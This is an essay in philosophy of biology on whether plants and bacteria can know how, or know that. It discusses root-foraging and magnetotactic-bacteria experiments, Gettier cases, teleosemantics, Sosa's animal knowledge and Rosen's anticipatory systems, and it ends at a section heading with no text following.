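A pea seedling can grow more root in one patch of soil than in another. *Decision Making in Plants* (Lee, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, 2023) describes a 2016 experiment in which Dener and colleagues divided each plant's roots between two pots. Both pots supplied the same amount of nutrients on average, but the level was constant in one and fluctuated in the other. The plants grew more root in the fluctuating pot when the average was too low for their needs, and more in the constant pot when it was high enough.

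This fits the theory of risk that biologists apply to foraging animals. A plant that would starve on the steady supply has little to lose by risking the variable one, while a well-fed plant has no need to take that risk. The result is some evidence of success across varied conditions, because the peas had no fixed response to fluctuation. However, the evidence Lee and colleagues report is about where the roots grew, and the claim that this was the better place comes from the theory.

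Roots also correct their course. If someone lays a potted pea on its side, the main root curves until it points down again. Hedblom writes in *An Argumentation for Embodied Plant Cognition with Parallels from Animal Cognition* that when a tilt leaves the plant's gravity-sensing starch grains in the wrong place, the cells send out chemical signals that redirect growth. This also helps a root get past a stone. The root bends, grows along the stone's surface, and turns downwards again once it clears the edge.

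That is correction in a thin sense, because the root responds to its present angle and not to the result of an earlier attempt, whereas Ryle's soldier changes his aim because his last shot went wide. Lee and colleagues also report that some plants put more resources into roots where nutrients are increasing than into roots where nutrients are more plentiful but not increasing. This comes a little closer, because the plant responds to change over time and not just to present amounts. Better evidence would come from an experiment in which a plant put resources into a promising patch that turned out to be poor, and then searched differently.

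None of these root experiments tested whether a plant improves with experience. To test that, someone would have to give the same plant the same problem twice and show that it did better the second time, and not just because it had grown. Researchers have tried conditioning pea seedlings, with disputed results, but they measured the direction of shoot growth. Roots have improved over evolutionary time, but Ryle's mark requires an individual to get better.

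There is good evidence that the pea shows the first mark of know-how, weak evidence that it shows the second, and no evidence that its roots show the third. The case for know-how is therefore stronger for the pea than for the clock, but much weaker than for the mountaineer.

### Do plants make decisions?

Lee and colleagues make the bolder claim that plants decide. They say that an organism makes a decision when it selects between courses of action by evaluating them using information it has collected. Many theorists already credit bacteria with decisions in this sense, because a bacterium compares chemical levels over time and switches between swimming and tumbling accordingly. Lee and colleagues argue that plants select between patterns of growth in much the same way, so anyone who accepts that bacteria make decisions should accept that plants do too.

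Two of their examples are climbers. Dodder, a parasitic vine, grows towards a tomato plant in preference to wheat, which is a poorer host, but if there is only wheat it will grow towards that, more slowly. Seedlings of the tropical vine *Monstera gigantea* head for dark patches, which tend to be the bases of tree trunks, and once they reach a trunk they switch to climbing towards the light. (One sentence in the paper has the seedlings heading for light patches, but this must be a slip, since the paper itself calls the behaviour "dark-oriented".)

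Velvetleaf, a weed, spreads its roots widely when it grows alone, whether the nutrients in the soil are even or patchy. When it has a competitor, its roots keep away from the neighbour's in even soil but share space with them much more readily in patchy soil. Its response to a neighbour therefore depends on the soil, which is hard to explain as a single reflex. Ryle said that know-how, unlike a reflex, is not a "single-track" disposition.

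Lee and colleagues answer two objections well. The first is that a plant has nothing in charge to make decisions. A medicinal leech has no central controller either, yet it chooses between swimming and crawling through the combined effect of 21 separate clusters of nerve cells. The second objection is that plants do not behave because they do not move. Plants do move, mostly by growing, and this is obvious in time-lapse film.

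It is less clear that anything in a plant *evaluates* its options. When a maize root reaches a fork, it grows towards ethylene gas and away from the chemical methyl jasmonate, and mixtures of chemicals have effects of their own. The root may be weighing these chemicals up, but several influences can determine a direction without anything comparing them, as wind and current do for an empty boat. Lee and colleagues would answer that an organism, unlike the boat, has control mechanisms that measure conditions and regulate its activity to keep it alive. They concede that biologists know less about these mechanisms in plants than in bacteria, so the case for evaluation is weaker in plants.

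They also suggest that if research on bacteria and plants leads to discoveries about human decisions, we should consider accepting that bacteria and plants make decisions too. This does not follow. Biologists have learned a great deal about cancer from the genes that control cell division in yeast, even though yeast doesn't get cancer.

Deciding is also different from knowing how. Ryle describes a drunkard at a chessboard who happens to make the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. He may well have decided on the move, but he did not know what he was doing. The research on plant decisions supports the first mark of know-how, flexible success, but has little bearing on the other two.

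### Knowledge in the body

Some philosophers think that this approach uses the wrong standard for knowledge. Simpson (2023), in *A Posthumanist Social Epistemology*, argues that philosophers tie knowledge to language out of a bias in favour of humans, and that other organisms have tacit knowledge, which they hold in their bodies and cannot put into words. His main example, which he takes from the physicist Karen Barad, is the brittlestar, a relative of the starfish. It has no brain or eyes, but it detects shadows, finds hiding places and flees from predators. It can shed an arm to distract a predator and then grow it back. Simpson concludes that it is more accurate to say that brittlestars consist of knowledge than that they have it.

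But brittlestars have nerves, so they are poor evidence about organisms that have none. Simpson discusses plants mainly through the work of the botanist Robin Wall Kimmerer, who describes them as teachers. People can learn from things that know nothing, such as rocks, so the fact that they can also learn from plants does not show that plants know anything.

Simpson is more persuasive when he draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi holds that a fish has true knowledge when it can tell prey from bait, which is at least something a fish can get wrong. Following two of Polanyi's interpreters, Simpson adds that inherited dispositions are not yet skills, because an animal has to make its own effort to fit them to its situation. If so, the individual contributes something to what it knows, which would partly answer those who think that inherited knowledge is not the organism's own.

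The evidence that plants or bacteria can know how to do something is thin. Only some magpies passed a mirror test of self-recognition, and Simpson infers that those birds had learned the ability individually. They may have, but individuals can also differ from birth, as colour-blind people do. He offers nothing comparable for plants. He also says that an organism's continued existence is evidence that it is a competent knower. By that standard every living thing is a competent knower, including organisms that have just been lucky, and there would be no point in testing any of them for know-how. Simpson gives a good reason not to require language for know-how, but that does not show that any plant or bacterium has a skill.

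### The intellectualist challenge

Most philosophers sided with Ryle for decades. Then in 2001 Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that after all. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, quotes their analysis of the sentence "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle". It is true if and only if there is some relevant way *w* such that:

1. Hannah knows that *w* is a way for her to ride a bicycle;
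2. she thinks of this "under a practical mode of presentation".

Their main argument is linguistic. "Mary knows where her piano is" means that Mary knows a truth that answers the question "Where is her piano?" "Knows how to" seems to work the same way, as do "knows who" and "knows what to do". So Hannah should know how to ride a bicycle if she knows a truth that answers the question of how she could ride one.

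The second condition addresses an obvious problem. Suppose a swimming instructor points to someone in the pool and tells a pupil, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The pupil believes this, and it is true, but she would still sink. Intellectualists say she knows this truth only by observation, not in the practical manner that swimmers do. Critics find the idea of a practical manner obscure and suspect it is know-how under another name. The intellectualist Carlotta Pavese compares the practical manner to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the machine can already carry out.

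If intellectualism is right, an organism that knows no truths does not know how to do anything. A bacterium finding food would then be like Hannah digesting her lunch, which Stanley and Williamson say she does without knowing how to.

The comparison with digestion poses a difficulty for defenders of plant know-how even if intellectualism is wrong. Digestion adjusts to different meals, and the gut corrects its own acidity. The immune system improves with experience, which is why vaccines work, but we don't say that a vaccinated child knows how to fight measles. So bodily processes can show all three marks without amounting to know-how.

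The best reply is that know-how belongs to whole organisms and concerns what they do, not what goes on inside them. The whole bacterium swims towards food. Lee and colleagues note that when a plant grows more root in one place, it often grows less in another, which suggests that the plant coordinates its roots as a whole. That makes root growth look more like behaviour than digestion does, though the line between behaviour and internal processes is not sharp.

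### Replies to intellectualism

One reply is that it seems obvious that a dog can know how to catch a Frisbee, but much less obvious that it knows any truths about catching. Stanley and Williamson answer that people also say things like "Fido knows that his owner is arriving". This answer is less convincing for insects. People say that ants know how to carry food back to the nest, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there is less evidence that insects have the concepts that knowing a truth seems to require. It describes a different answer as more promising, namely that the state that explains what an ant does may not be the one that explains what a skilled person does, even if we use the same words for both. This answer applies even more strongly to bacteria, and the fact that it sounds natural to say they know how to find food is not much evidence that they do.

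Another reply is that the linguistic argument relies too heavily on English. French speakers say *Marie sait nager*, literally "Marie knows to swim", with no word for "how", and Russian has a separate verb for this kind of knowing. Intellectualists have proposed ways to account for these sentences, but the argument looks less secure than it does for English alone.

Psychology provides a third. After brain surgery for epilepsy, a patient known as H.M. could not form new memories of facts. Yet over ten trials he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, apparently without gaining any knowledge of facts. Intellectualists point out that H.M. needed fresh instructions before each trial, so knowledge of facts played some part. His need for instructions also makes his case a poor guide to organisms that could not understand them. *A Cognitive Perspective on Knowledge How*,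 which argues from psychology that intellectualism is implausible, stays neutral on whether even animals can be skilled.

### Ability and intention

Philosophers disagree about whether know-how is a kind of knowledge-that, but both sides agree that it takes more than ability. If ability were enough, bacteria would know how to do many things. In an example from Katherine Hawley, Susie wants to annoy Joe and thinks that smoking will do it. Joe doesn't mind smoke, but he is annoyed when Susie taps on her cigarette packet, which she does without noticing whenever she smokes. She can annoy Joe whenever she tries, but she does not know how to annoy him. Carter and Czarnecki, in *(Anti)-Anti-Intellectualism and the Sufficiency Thesis*, note that cases of reliable ability without know-how have become a popular way to attack anti-intellectualism. Brogaard (2012), in *Knowledge-How*, counts abilities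 as know-how only if they essentially involve mental states. This would exclude digestion and, unless plants have mental states, root growth.

Ability may not be necessary for know-how either. A pianist who loses her arms can no longer play, but she still seems to know how. Some anti-intellectualists reply that she keeps a general ability and has lost only the means to use it. Either way, she can still show what she knows by teaching or by spotting a pupil's wrong fingering. A pea plant that could no longer direct its roots would have no other way to show that it knew how, so it is hard to see what "know-how" adds to "ability" in the plant's case.

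Susie cannot annoy Joe *intentionally*, and many philosophers accept that knowing how to do something involves being able to do it intentionally. This is a serious obstacle to saying that plants and bacteria know how to do things, and it does not depend on intellectualism. Knowing how may also require belief after all, because several influential theories hold that acting intentionally requires a belief about the means. Kieran Setiya disputes this with the case of a man who has recovered from paralysis without realising it. The man can clench his fist on purpose, though he does not believe he will succeed. But he still forms an intention, and nobody has shown that roots form intentions.

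The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed that to believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. On this account a believer need not consider or state anything, so intellectualists could credit quite simple creatures with know-how, provided that the creatures have something like desires and something like beliefs that can be true or false. Whether a bacterium knows how to find food would then depend on whether it can know *that* food lies ahead.

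## Whether a plant or a bacterium can know that something is so

A person who knows that food lies ahead has usually settled the question and could say how. A bacterium can't have done that, but a rudimentary kind of knowledge-that might ask for less. It would need an internal state that:

1. is about some condition, such as food in a certain direction;
2. is right or wrong, depending on whether the condition holds;
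3. guides what the organism does;
4. is right, when it is right, for some reason other than luck.

A state like this would have some of the functions of a belief. It might still not be one, because the animals that philosophers usually credit with beliefs can do more with their information. But an organism without such a state is unlikely to know that anything is so.

### A bacterium that is right by luck

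When the receptors of McGinn's bacterium register chemicals drifting from nearby food, one might think the bacterium knows that the food is there. McGinn then imagines that the chemicals come from a freak lightning strike that disturbed the water, and that food happens to lie just where they suggest. The receptors are working and such chemicals usually do mean food, but the bacterium is right only by luck. McGinn concludes that it does not know there is food nearby, just as Smith did not know about the ten coins.

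A more ordinary example would also work. In 1969 the American biochemist Julius Adler reported that the gut bacterium *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can hardly use as food. If someone released one of these chemicals at a spot in a dish where there happened to be real food, the bacteria would reach the food by luck.

McGinn concludes that "bacteria have knowledge because they are subject to Gettier cases." But the lightning case needs only a detector that can give the right answer for the wrong reason, and a smoke alarm can do that. Suppose that steam from a shower sets off the alarm in a house where, by coincidence, a fire has just started behind a closed door. The alarm is in good order and smoke normally sets it off, but this time it is right by luck. Nobody would conclude from this that smoke alarms know things.

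McGinn can argue from luck to knowledge because he has already granted that bacteria know. In his verdict, he says that the bacterium "can (as we agreed) possess knowledge". Calling the lightning story a Gettier case assumes that the bacterium would have known about the food if there had been no lightning. A sceptic can describe the same events without that assumption, by saying that the cell normally detects food but in the lightning case merely swims towards some.

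His other parallels have the same weakness. He points out that scientists could in principle simulate a bacterium's whole chemical environment, making it a "bacteria in a membrane" with the same sceptical problem that philosophers raise about human experience. But an engineer can do the same to a smoke alarm by testing it in a chamber full of artificial smoke.

The lightning case does show that the difference between detecting something and being lucky does not depend on belief or consciousness. Dretske explained the difference in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* by saying that a person knows that something is so if the information that it is so causes them to believe it. The chemicals from the lightning carry no information about food, so whatever they cause in the bacterium cannot be knowledge of food. McGinn still needs a reason to think that the cell has a state that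 is *about* food.

### Content without belief

In philosophy, the content of a state is what the state is about. Dretske and the American philosopher Ruth Millikan tried to explain content without first assuming a mind that supplies it. Both appeal to biological function, an approach called teleosemantics.

Dretske began with indication. In the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* attributes to him, a state R indicates a condition C if and only if:

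- C in fact obtains;
- the probability of C, given R and certain background conditions, is one.

A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, provided that only visitors ring doorbells in that neighbourhood. Indication cannot be mistaken, because if nobody is there, the ringing does not indicate that somebody is. Dretske therefore added the idea of function to account for error. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much petrol is left, and it can fail to do so. Similarly, an organism's state represents C if natural selection or learning gave it the function of indicating C, and it misrepresents if it later occurs without C.

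This definition is hard for a bacterium to meet, since no chemical at its surface makes it *certain* that food is present. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation with function fails, though he thinks the way it fails points towards a better theory.

Millikan explains what a state represents by starting from how an organism uses it. The chapter *Teleosemantics* illustrates the idea with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call and look up when they hear the eagle call. Each call represents the circumstance in which the response to it would help the monkeys survive. The producer and the user of a signal can also be parts of one organism. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark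 moves past, and its prey-catching system responds by shooting out the tongue. Frogs with this system flourished because it fed them, which it did only when there was food where they snapped. So on Millikan's theory the signal means that there is frog food there. The signal only had to be right often enough for ancestral frogs to benefit.

Millikan's theory extends easily to plants. A Venus flytrap closes when something touches the small trigger hairs inside its leaves. Closing has fed these plants when the trap held an insect or a spider, so the state that sets off the closing means, roughly, that there is prey. If someone touches the hairs with a pencil, the state is false. Artiga argues in *Strong Liberal Representationalism* that many simple detectors like this one are genuine representations. Millikan is less enthusiastic. Artiga quotes her as saying that they count as representations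 only "in the way zero is a number". Others take such examples as a reason to reject teleosemantics. Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, reports Tyler Burge's objection that all theories of this kind imply that representation occurs in too many places, and then defends one such theory.

Teleosemantics gives a reason to treat the bacterium differently from the smoke alarm. Natural selection gave the bacterium's receptors their function, and the bacterium itself goes without food when they fail, whereas the alarm's function came from its designers and matters to the people in the house.

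### Bacteria that steer by magnetism

The main test case for these theories is a group of bacteria that build chains of tiny magnetic crystals, or magnetosomes. Kirschvink's *South-Seeking Magnetic Bacteria* explains that the crystals line the cell up with the Earth's magnetic field, like a compass needle. The bacteria live where oxygen is scarce, typically where mud meets water. If something stirs up the mud and exposes northern species to oxygen-rich water, they swim towards magnetic north. In the northern hemisphere the field dips into the ground, so swimming north also takes them down, away from the oxygen.

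A bar magnet held nearby can lead the bacteria up instead. Moving them to the southern hemisphere could in principle do the same, because the field there points up out of the ground.

Weigel and Pfeiffer (2026), in *Directional matching of swimming polarity provides a competitive advantage during bacterial magneto-aerotaxis*, measured the effect of a mismatched magnetic field without moving the bacteria. They grew one species for about ten generations in still tubes with more oxygen at the top than at the bottom, under an artificial field that pointed as the Earth's does in either the northern or the southern hemisphere. Most of the cells came to swim in the direction that suited the field they had grown in. They then put samples into thin glass tubes that let in oxygen at one end. In such tubes, the cells gather in a band at the low oxygen level they prefer. When the field was that of the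 opposite hemisphere, the band's peak brightness, a measure of how many cells had reached it, was 70 to 75 per cent lower than for cells suited to that field.

For some bacteria, a misleading magnetic field is worse than none. Mao, Egli and colleagues (2022) kept mud from a German lake in a tank and counted two kinds of magnetic bacteria in it, one round and one rod-shaped (*Magnetotactic advantage in stable sediment by long-term observations of magnetotactic bacteria*). When they cancelled the Earth's field for six months, the number of round bacteria showed no clear change. When they reversed a vertical field every 24 hours, the round bacteria fell from about 14 per microlitre to 0.5. The rod-shaped bacteria fell by about half in both conditions.

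### Is the state about north or about oxygen?

These bacteria can clearly go wrong, at great cost to themselves. Philosophers disagree about whether they are wrong *about* anything.

Dretske raised the case in 1986, when he was looking for a mistake that occurs in nature without anyone to interpret it. He decided that it was not a clear example, because the function of the magnetosomes can be described equally well in two ways. If their function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, a bacterium that follows a bar magnet upwards is misrepresenting its surroundings. If it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the bacterium makes no mistake, because the magnet has changed that direction and the magnetosomes show it correctly. Natural selection does not settle which description is right, because the magnetosomes helped the bacteria find low oxygen *by* lining up with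 the field.

His solution at that time was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, its state cannot be about any fixed list of signs, so it must be about the thing itself. The magnetic bacteria cannot learn new signs. According to an earlier version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barry Loewer replied that every animal eventually dies, and at that point its list of signs is complete.

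On Millikan's theory, the state is about the direction away from oxygen, because following the magnetic field helped ancestral bacteria only when it led them that way. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* put its content as "this way is away from the poisonous oxygen". A bacterium therefore misrepresents its surroundings if a magnet leads it upwards or if it is in the wrong hemisphere.

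Critics think Millikan reaches this answer too easily. The philosopher Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which enjoy the sight of red and climb a hill every morning to see it. The climb keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and this is the only reason the kimu's ability to detect red has spread. Millikan's theory implies that the kimu's inner state is about the absence of snorf, although a kimu might never have seen a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result, replying that what a state represents need not be what causes it, since no creature can directly sense that its food is nutritious.

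Karen Neander, who also based content on function, looked at what a sensory system was selected to respond *to*. A frog's eye cannot respond to nutritional value, so its signal is about something small, dark and moving. By the same reasoning, the magnetosomes respond to magnetism and not to oxygen, so their state is about the direction of the field, and a bar magnet does not make it false. But Weigel and Pfeiffer note that a strong magnetic pulse can reverse the magnetism of the crystals, and then the cell swims south where it would have swum north. Even on Neander's theory, that cell seems to have the direction of the field wrong.

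So how often the bacterium is mistaken depends on the choice of theory. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses the problem of choosing between such contents. It lists more than a dozen attempts to solve the problem and reports a consensus that none is convincing.

The bacteria can sense oxygen directly as well as follow magnetic fields, and Weigel and Pfeiffer describe the oxygen sense as dominant. This complicates Dretske's problem, which philosophers usually present as if the bacteria had only one way of finding low oxygen. In earlier work on the same species, cells without oxygen swam towards the opposite magnetic pole and turned back as soon as oxygen returned. Mutants with no magnetosomes gathered at the right depth about as well as magnetic cells in a matching field, though magnetism may help more in real mud than in a glass tube.

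The function of the magnetosomes is also uncertain, which matters because Dretske, Millikan and Neander all derive content from function. Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Magnetic Misfits* (2006) describes a bacterium from New England that swims south when oxygen is high, which should take it up towards more oxygen. Arash Komeili, who studies magnetosomes, calls navigation "the best guess that we have" in the American Society for Microbiology's *How Magnetotactic Bacteria Power Biomedical Innovation*.

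The cell may have no separate internal state for the theories to apply to. The field turns the whole cell, even a dead one, as wind turns a weathervane. A living cell's flagella then push it along the line it is already on.

The oxygen sense is a better example for anyone who thinks that bacteria can know something. It produces an internal signal that changes how the cell swims. Oxygen both triggers this signal and matters to the cell, so Dretske, Millikan and Neander should all agree about the signal's content. A bacterium that a magnet has led upwards is then right that there is too much oxygen around it, and if it makes a mistake, the mistake is about which direction leads away from the oxygen.

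### Dretske's demand for individual learning

In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske no longer required learning for a state to have content. He still thought learning was necessary for that content to explain what the organism does. One of his examples is the scarlet gilia, a wildflower of the American West. Early in the summer its flowers are red and attract hummingbirds. When the hummingbirds migrate, it produces paler flowers, which suit the hawkmoths that remain.

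According to Dretske, this particular plant changes colour because of the genes it inherited. He allows that a state inside the plant may indicate that the hummingbirds are leaving, but he denies that what the state indicates explains the change. The hummingbirds' migration explains why plants with those genes left more seeds in earlier generations. He compares natural selection to a man called Clyde who prefers redheads. Clyde's preference may explain why he is going out with Doris, but not why she has red hair.

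Learning is different because it changes the individual. In Dretske's terms, the *triggering* cause of a movement explains why it happens now, and the *structuring* cause explains why the organism responds to that trigger with that movement. Suppose a bird has had several unpleasant encounters with wasps and now avoids anything with yellow and black stripes. The triggering cause of the avoidance is a striped insect, and the structuring cause is that the sight of stripes meant a bad meal in the bird's own past.

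In *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, Ganson describes a way to test the difference. Some predators avoid brightly coloured poisonous frogs by instinct, since a single attempt to eat one could kill them. If such predators were isolated in a place where every bright frog was a harmless mimic, they would still avoid the frogs, even though the colours no longer meant poison there. An animal that had learned to avoid a colour would usually stop once the colour no longer predicted anything bad, unless avoiding it had become a habit. Dretske infers that meaning affects behaviour only in the learned case.

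Daniel Dennett similarly distinguished "Darwinian" creatures, which adapt only through mutation and natural selection, from "Skinnerian" creatures, which also adapt by trial and error within their own lives (Godfrey-Smith 2025, *Towers and Trees*). Dretske would deny that the content of a Darwinian creature's states explains its behaviour.

Artiga replies that philosophers have largely abandoned the premise behind the comparison with Clyde, that selection cannot explain why an individual has a trait. Neander argues that this premise is wrong because selection works over many rounds. A complicated trait needs many genetic changes, and selection for the early ones makes an organism with all of them much more likely to arise. Clyde's preference, by contrast, does nothing to produce redheads. If Neander is right, the hummingbirds' past migrations are part of the reason that colour-changing gilias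 exist.

Another reply is that learning also explains present behavior by past events. The insect that the bird avoids today may be a harmless hoverfly, so the bird avoids it because of what stripes used to mean. Dretske can answer that this was at least the bird's *own* past. That is a real difference, but it seems to concern who acquired the information, not whether the information matters.

The demand also has an odd consequence for humans. Babies perceive some things through systems they did not learn to use, and some psychologists think people are born with a few concepts. If the demand is right, what those perceptions and concepts are about can never help to explain what a baby does.

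Ganson instead argues that even if information does not explain why an inherited response occurs, it can explain why the response *succeeds*. Many plants use the length of the night to time their flowering, and growers use artificial light to make them bloom out of season. The light still triggers flowering through the plant's receptors, but the signal no longer corresponds to the right season, so the flowering fails in its biological purpose. This also answers William Ramsey, who compares simple receptors to the firing pin of a gun, which just passes on the effect of the trigger. A gun can work without its firing pin carrying information about anything else, but the plant's receptors serve the plant well only if the length of the night corresponds to the season.

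Dretske could accept all of this, since he was trying to explain behaviour, not why it succeeds. But its success may be more relevant to the question of knowledge, since Kornblith thinks that ethologists need the concept of knowledge roughly to explain that success. If Kornblith is right, failing Dretske's test does not rule out an inherited state as knowledge. But Ganson shows only that such states carry information, and a state can do that without being a belief.

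### Sosa's animal knowledge

The American philosopher Ernest Sosa divides knowledge into two grades, and the lower one, animal knowledge, sounds as if it might suit simple organisms. He explains it by comparing a belief to an archer's shot. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, and adroit if it shows skill. It can be both and still succeed by luck, for example if one gust blows the arrow off course and another blows it back. Sosa calls a shot *apt* if it is accurate because it is adroit. Animal knowledge is apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's competence. Reflective knowledge, the higher grade, also requires the believer to have some grasp of how reliable that belief is. A dog can have animal knowledge that its owner is at the door without ever considering whether its sense of smell is reliable.

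After the lightning strike, the response of McGinn's bacterium is accurate, because there is food, and adroit, because its receptors work as they should. But it is not apt, because it is not accurate as a result of the receptors working. On an ordinary day, the response is apt. In later work, Sosa also allows that a performance can get its aim from a biological function rather than from anyone's intention, so the bacterium does not need to intend anything.

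But not every apt performance is knowledge, since digestion can be apt too. Animal knowledge is apt *belief*, so bacteria have it only if some of their states are beliefs. Millikan's own work suggests a reason to doubt that any are. She describes some representations as both descriptive and directive, and calls them "pushmi-pullyu" representations. The oxygen signal seems to be one of these. It means something like "too much oxygen here, so change how you swim", and no part of it merely records that there is too much oxygen. A dog's belief about where its food is, by contrast, is separate from its desire to eat. Unless a bacterium or a plant can keep what it detects separate from what it does about it, it has apt detection, which is one grade below animal knowledge.

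## Rosen's formal theory of anticipatory systems

A bacterium's oxygen signal is about its current surroundings, but a tree that knew winter was coming would need a state about something that has not happened yet. This seems to raise a further difficulty, because future events cannot cause present ones. The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (1934–1998) tried to show that organisms can still respond to the future, in a sense he defined exactly. He wrote *Anticipatory Systems* (Rosen 2012) in the first half of 1979, when he feared he would soon have to give up research, and it was first published in 1985.

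### How a prediction can act in the present

Rosen defines an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself or its environment and can change its present state based on what the model predicts for a later time. In *An Introduction to the Ontology of Anticipation*, Poli (2014) distinguishes anticipation in this sense, which is part of how a system works, from forecasting, which is a strategy one system uses to understand the future of another. A tree could therefore anticipate winter without forecasting it.

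Rosen admits that, strictly speaking, an anticipatory system would be one whose present changes depend on future circumstances. Scientists rule such systems out, because causes do not come after their effects. His solution is a predictive model, which can "pull the future into the present". A system with a good model behaves much as if the future were acting on it, but it is responding to a prediction it has already derived from present and past information. For example, a forecast of rain can make someone take an umbrella even if the day turns out dry.

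Rosen contrasts anticipatory systems with reactive ones, which have no predictive model. Soto-Astorga and Letelier (2026), in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*, write the reactive scheme as a state equation:

E(t + k) = H(E(t), p₁, …, pₙ)

Here E(t) is the state of the system at time t, the p's are fixed parameters and H is the rule that takes the system from one state to a later one. For example, the temperature of a cup of coffee in ten minutes depends on its temperature now and on things like the cup and the room. *On Information and Complexity* (Rosen 1985) traces this scheme back to Newton and argues that it has room for three of Aristotle's four kinds of cause but not for the final cause, which is what something is for. *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems* (Louie 2010) concludes that science needs purposes and that anticipatory systems supply them without violating causality.

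Chrisley, in *Some Foundational Issues Concerning Anticipatory Systems*, gives a matching equation for anticipation:

S(t + 1) = F(S(t), S\*(t + 1, t))

The new term, S\*(t + 1, t), is the prediction that the system makes at time t about time t + 1. Chrisley added the second time label because an anticipation exists at one time and is about another. The two labels make it clear that nothing on the right-hand side comes from the future.

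However, the contrast with reactive systems is less sharp than it looks. As Chrisley points out, the prediction at time t is part of the system's state at time t. Substituting the system's rule for making predictions into the equation gives an equation of the reactive form, in which the next state depends only on the present one. So a system's overall equation cannot show whether it is anticipatory. That depends on whether some part of the system works as a model, and the theory therefore needs a good account of what a model is.

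### What makes one thing a model of another

In Rosen's scheme, a system A that anticipates something, B, needs a model, M, and effectors, which are the parts that act on the model's predictions. The effectors can change B directly, change what reaches B from outside, or reset the model.

M is a model of B if the following condition holds:

ε(T(b)) = T̃(ε(b))

Here b is the present state of B, ε is the encoding that matches each state of B with a state of M, T moves B forward in time, and T̃ moves M forward. Encoding and moving forward in time commute, meaning that letting B run and then encoding its future state gives the same result as encoding its present state and then running the model M forward.

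*On strong anticipation* (Stepp and Turvey, 2009) illustrates this with a baseball player who has to catch a high ball. One could measure the ball's current position and speed and use Newton's laws to calculate where and when it will land, or one could wait for it to land and measure then. If the laws and the measurements are right, both methods give the same result, but only the calculation gives it in time to catch the ball.

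For this reason Rosen wanted the model to run faster than the thing it models. Soto-Astorga and Letelier say this requirement follows from the commuting condition, but it does not. A copy that kept exactly in step with B would always meet the condition but would give no warning. Speed also does not seem to be strictly necessary. A daily clock inside a cell goes round once in 24 hours, exactly as fast as the day, but it can still prepare the cell for dawn if the preparations start at a point in the cycle two hours earlier. The organism needs a present state that reliably goes with a later condition, early enough to be useful.

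### Forward activation

Rosen's book works through an example called forward activation, and *Feed-forward activation in a theoretical first-order biochemical pathway* (1996) analyses a simple version of it. One enzyme in a cell turns a substance A₀ into A₁, a second turns A₁ into A₂, and a third turns A₂ into A₃. The cell has to keep A₂ at a set level, A\*, while the amount of A₀ depends on the cell's surroundings. A₀ also speeds up the third enzyme, which removes A₂, so when A₀ increases, the cell is ready to remove the extra A₂ by the time it forms.

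If each reaction proceeds at a rate constant k multiplied by the amount of its starting material, then:

dA₁/dt = k₁A₀ − k₂A₁

dA₂/dt = k₂A₁ − k₃A₂

A₂ stays at its set level only if the third enzyme removes exactly as much as arrives, which means that k₃ = k₂A₁/A\*. Putting this together with the first equation gives the rule that the third enzyme has to follow:

dk₃/dt = k₂(k₁A₀/A\* − k₃)

So k₃ must move towards a target set by A₀, at a pace set by k₂. A₁ behaves in the same way, apart from a difference of scale. An enzyme that responded to A₀ in this way would track A₁ without reacting to it, and in this sense it would contain a model of the pathway it belongs to.

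In a hypothetical example, k₁ is 1 per minute, k₂ is 0.5 per minute and the set level of A₂ is 10 units. When A₀ is at 10 units, ten units flow down the chain every minute, A₁ stays at 20, and a k₃ of 1 per minute keeps A₂ at its set level.

Now A₀ doubles to 20. Over the next few minutes A₁ climbs towards 40, and the flow into A₂ doubles. If nothing adjusts the third enzyme, A₂ rises to 20. If feedback from A₂ speeds up the enzyme, so that k₃ is always a tenth of A₂, then A₂ settles at about 14. A more elaborate kind of feedback could eventually bring A₂ back to 10, but feedback can only start to correct an error after it occurs. With forward activation, k₃ rises in step with the flow and A₂ stays at 10.

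Forward activation relies on the usual link between A₀ and A₂, and that link can break. Suppose A₀ stays at 20 but a new reaction diverts half of A₁ before it becomes A₂. Only ten units a minute now reach A₂, but the third enzyme is still activated to handle twenty. A₂ therefore falls to 5, whereas feedback would have kept it at 10.

Level at which A₂ settles, in illustrative units:

| Situation | No regulation | Feedback alone | Forward activation |
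|---|---|---|---|
| A₀ at 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A₀ doubles to 20 | 20 | 14 | 10 |
| A₀ at 20, half of A₁ lost | 10 | 10 | 5 |

In the last row, every enzyme works normally, but the model no longer fits. According to Soto-Astorga and Letelier, Rosen thought all models eventually fail this way because they leave out most of the influences on what they model. He called the period for which a model is good enough its temporal span.

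In her preface to the second edition, Rosen's daughter Judith describes plants that fail in the same way. Native plants in western New York begin to go dormant in the second half of August, prompted by cues such as changing day length. Many of the "annuals" sold there are perennials from places without such winters, and they keep flowering until the first freeze kills them. In his introductory essay to the same edition, Mihai Nadin mentions another of Rosen's examples, a single cell that steers by light. If dark places tend to be damp, a cell that moves into the dark can use light to find moisture, even if light itself neither helps nor harms it.

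Judith Rosen thinks plants must contain models because growers can fool them into flowering for Easter or Christmas. But this shows only that plants respond to a cue and not to whatever the cue usually goes with. Steam can also fool a smoke alarm, which few people would say has a model of the house.

### Does one enzyme deserve the word "model"?

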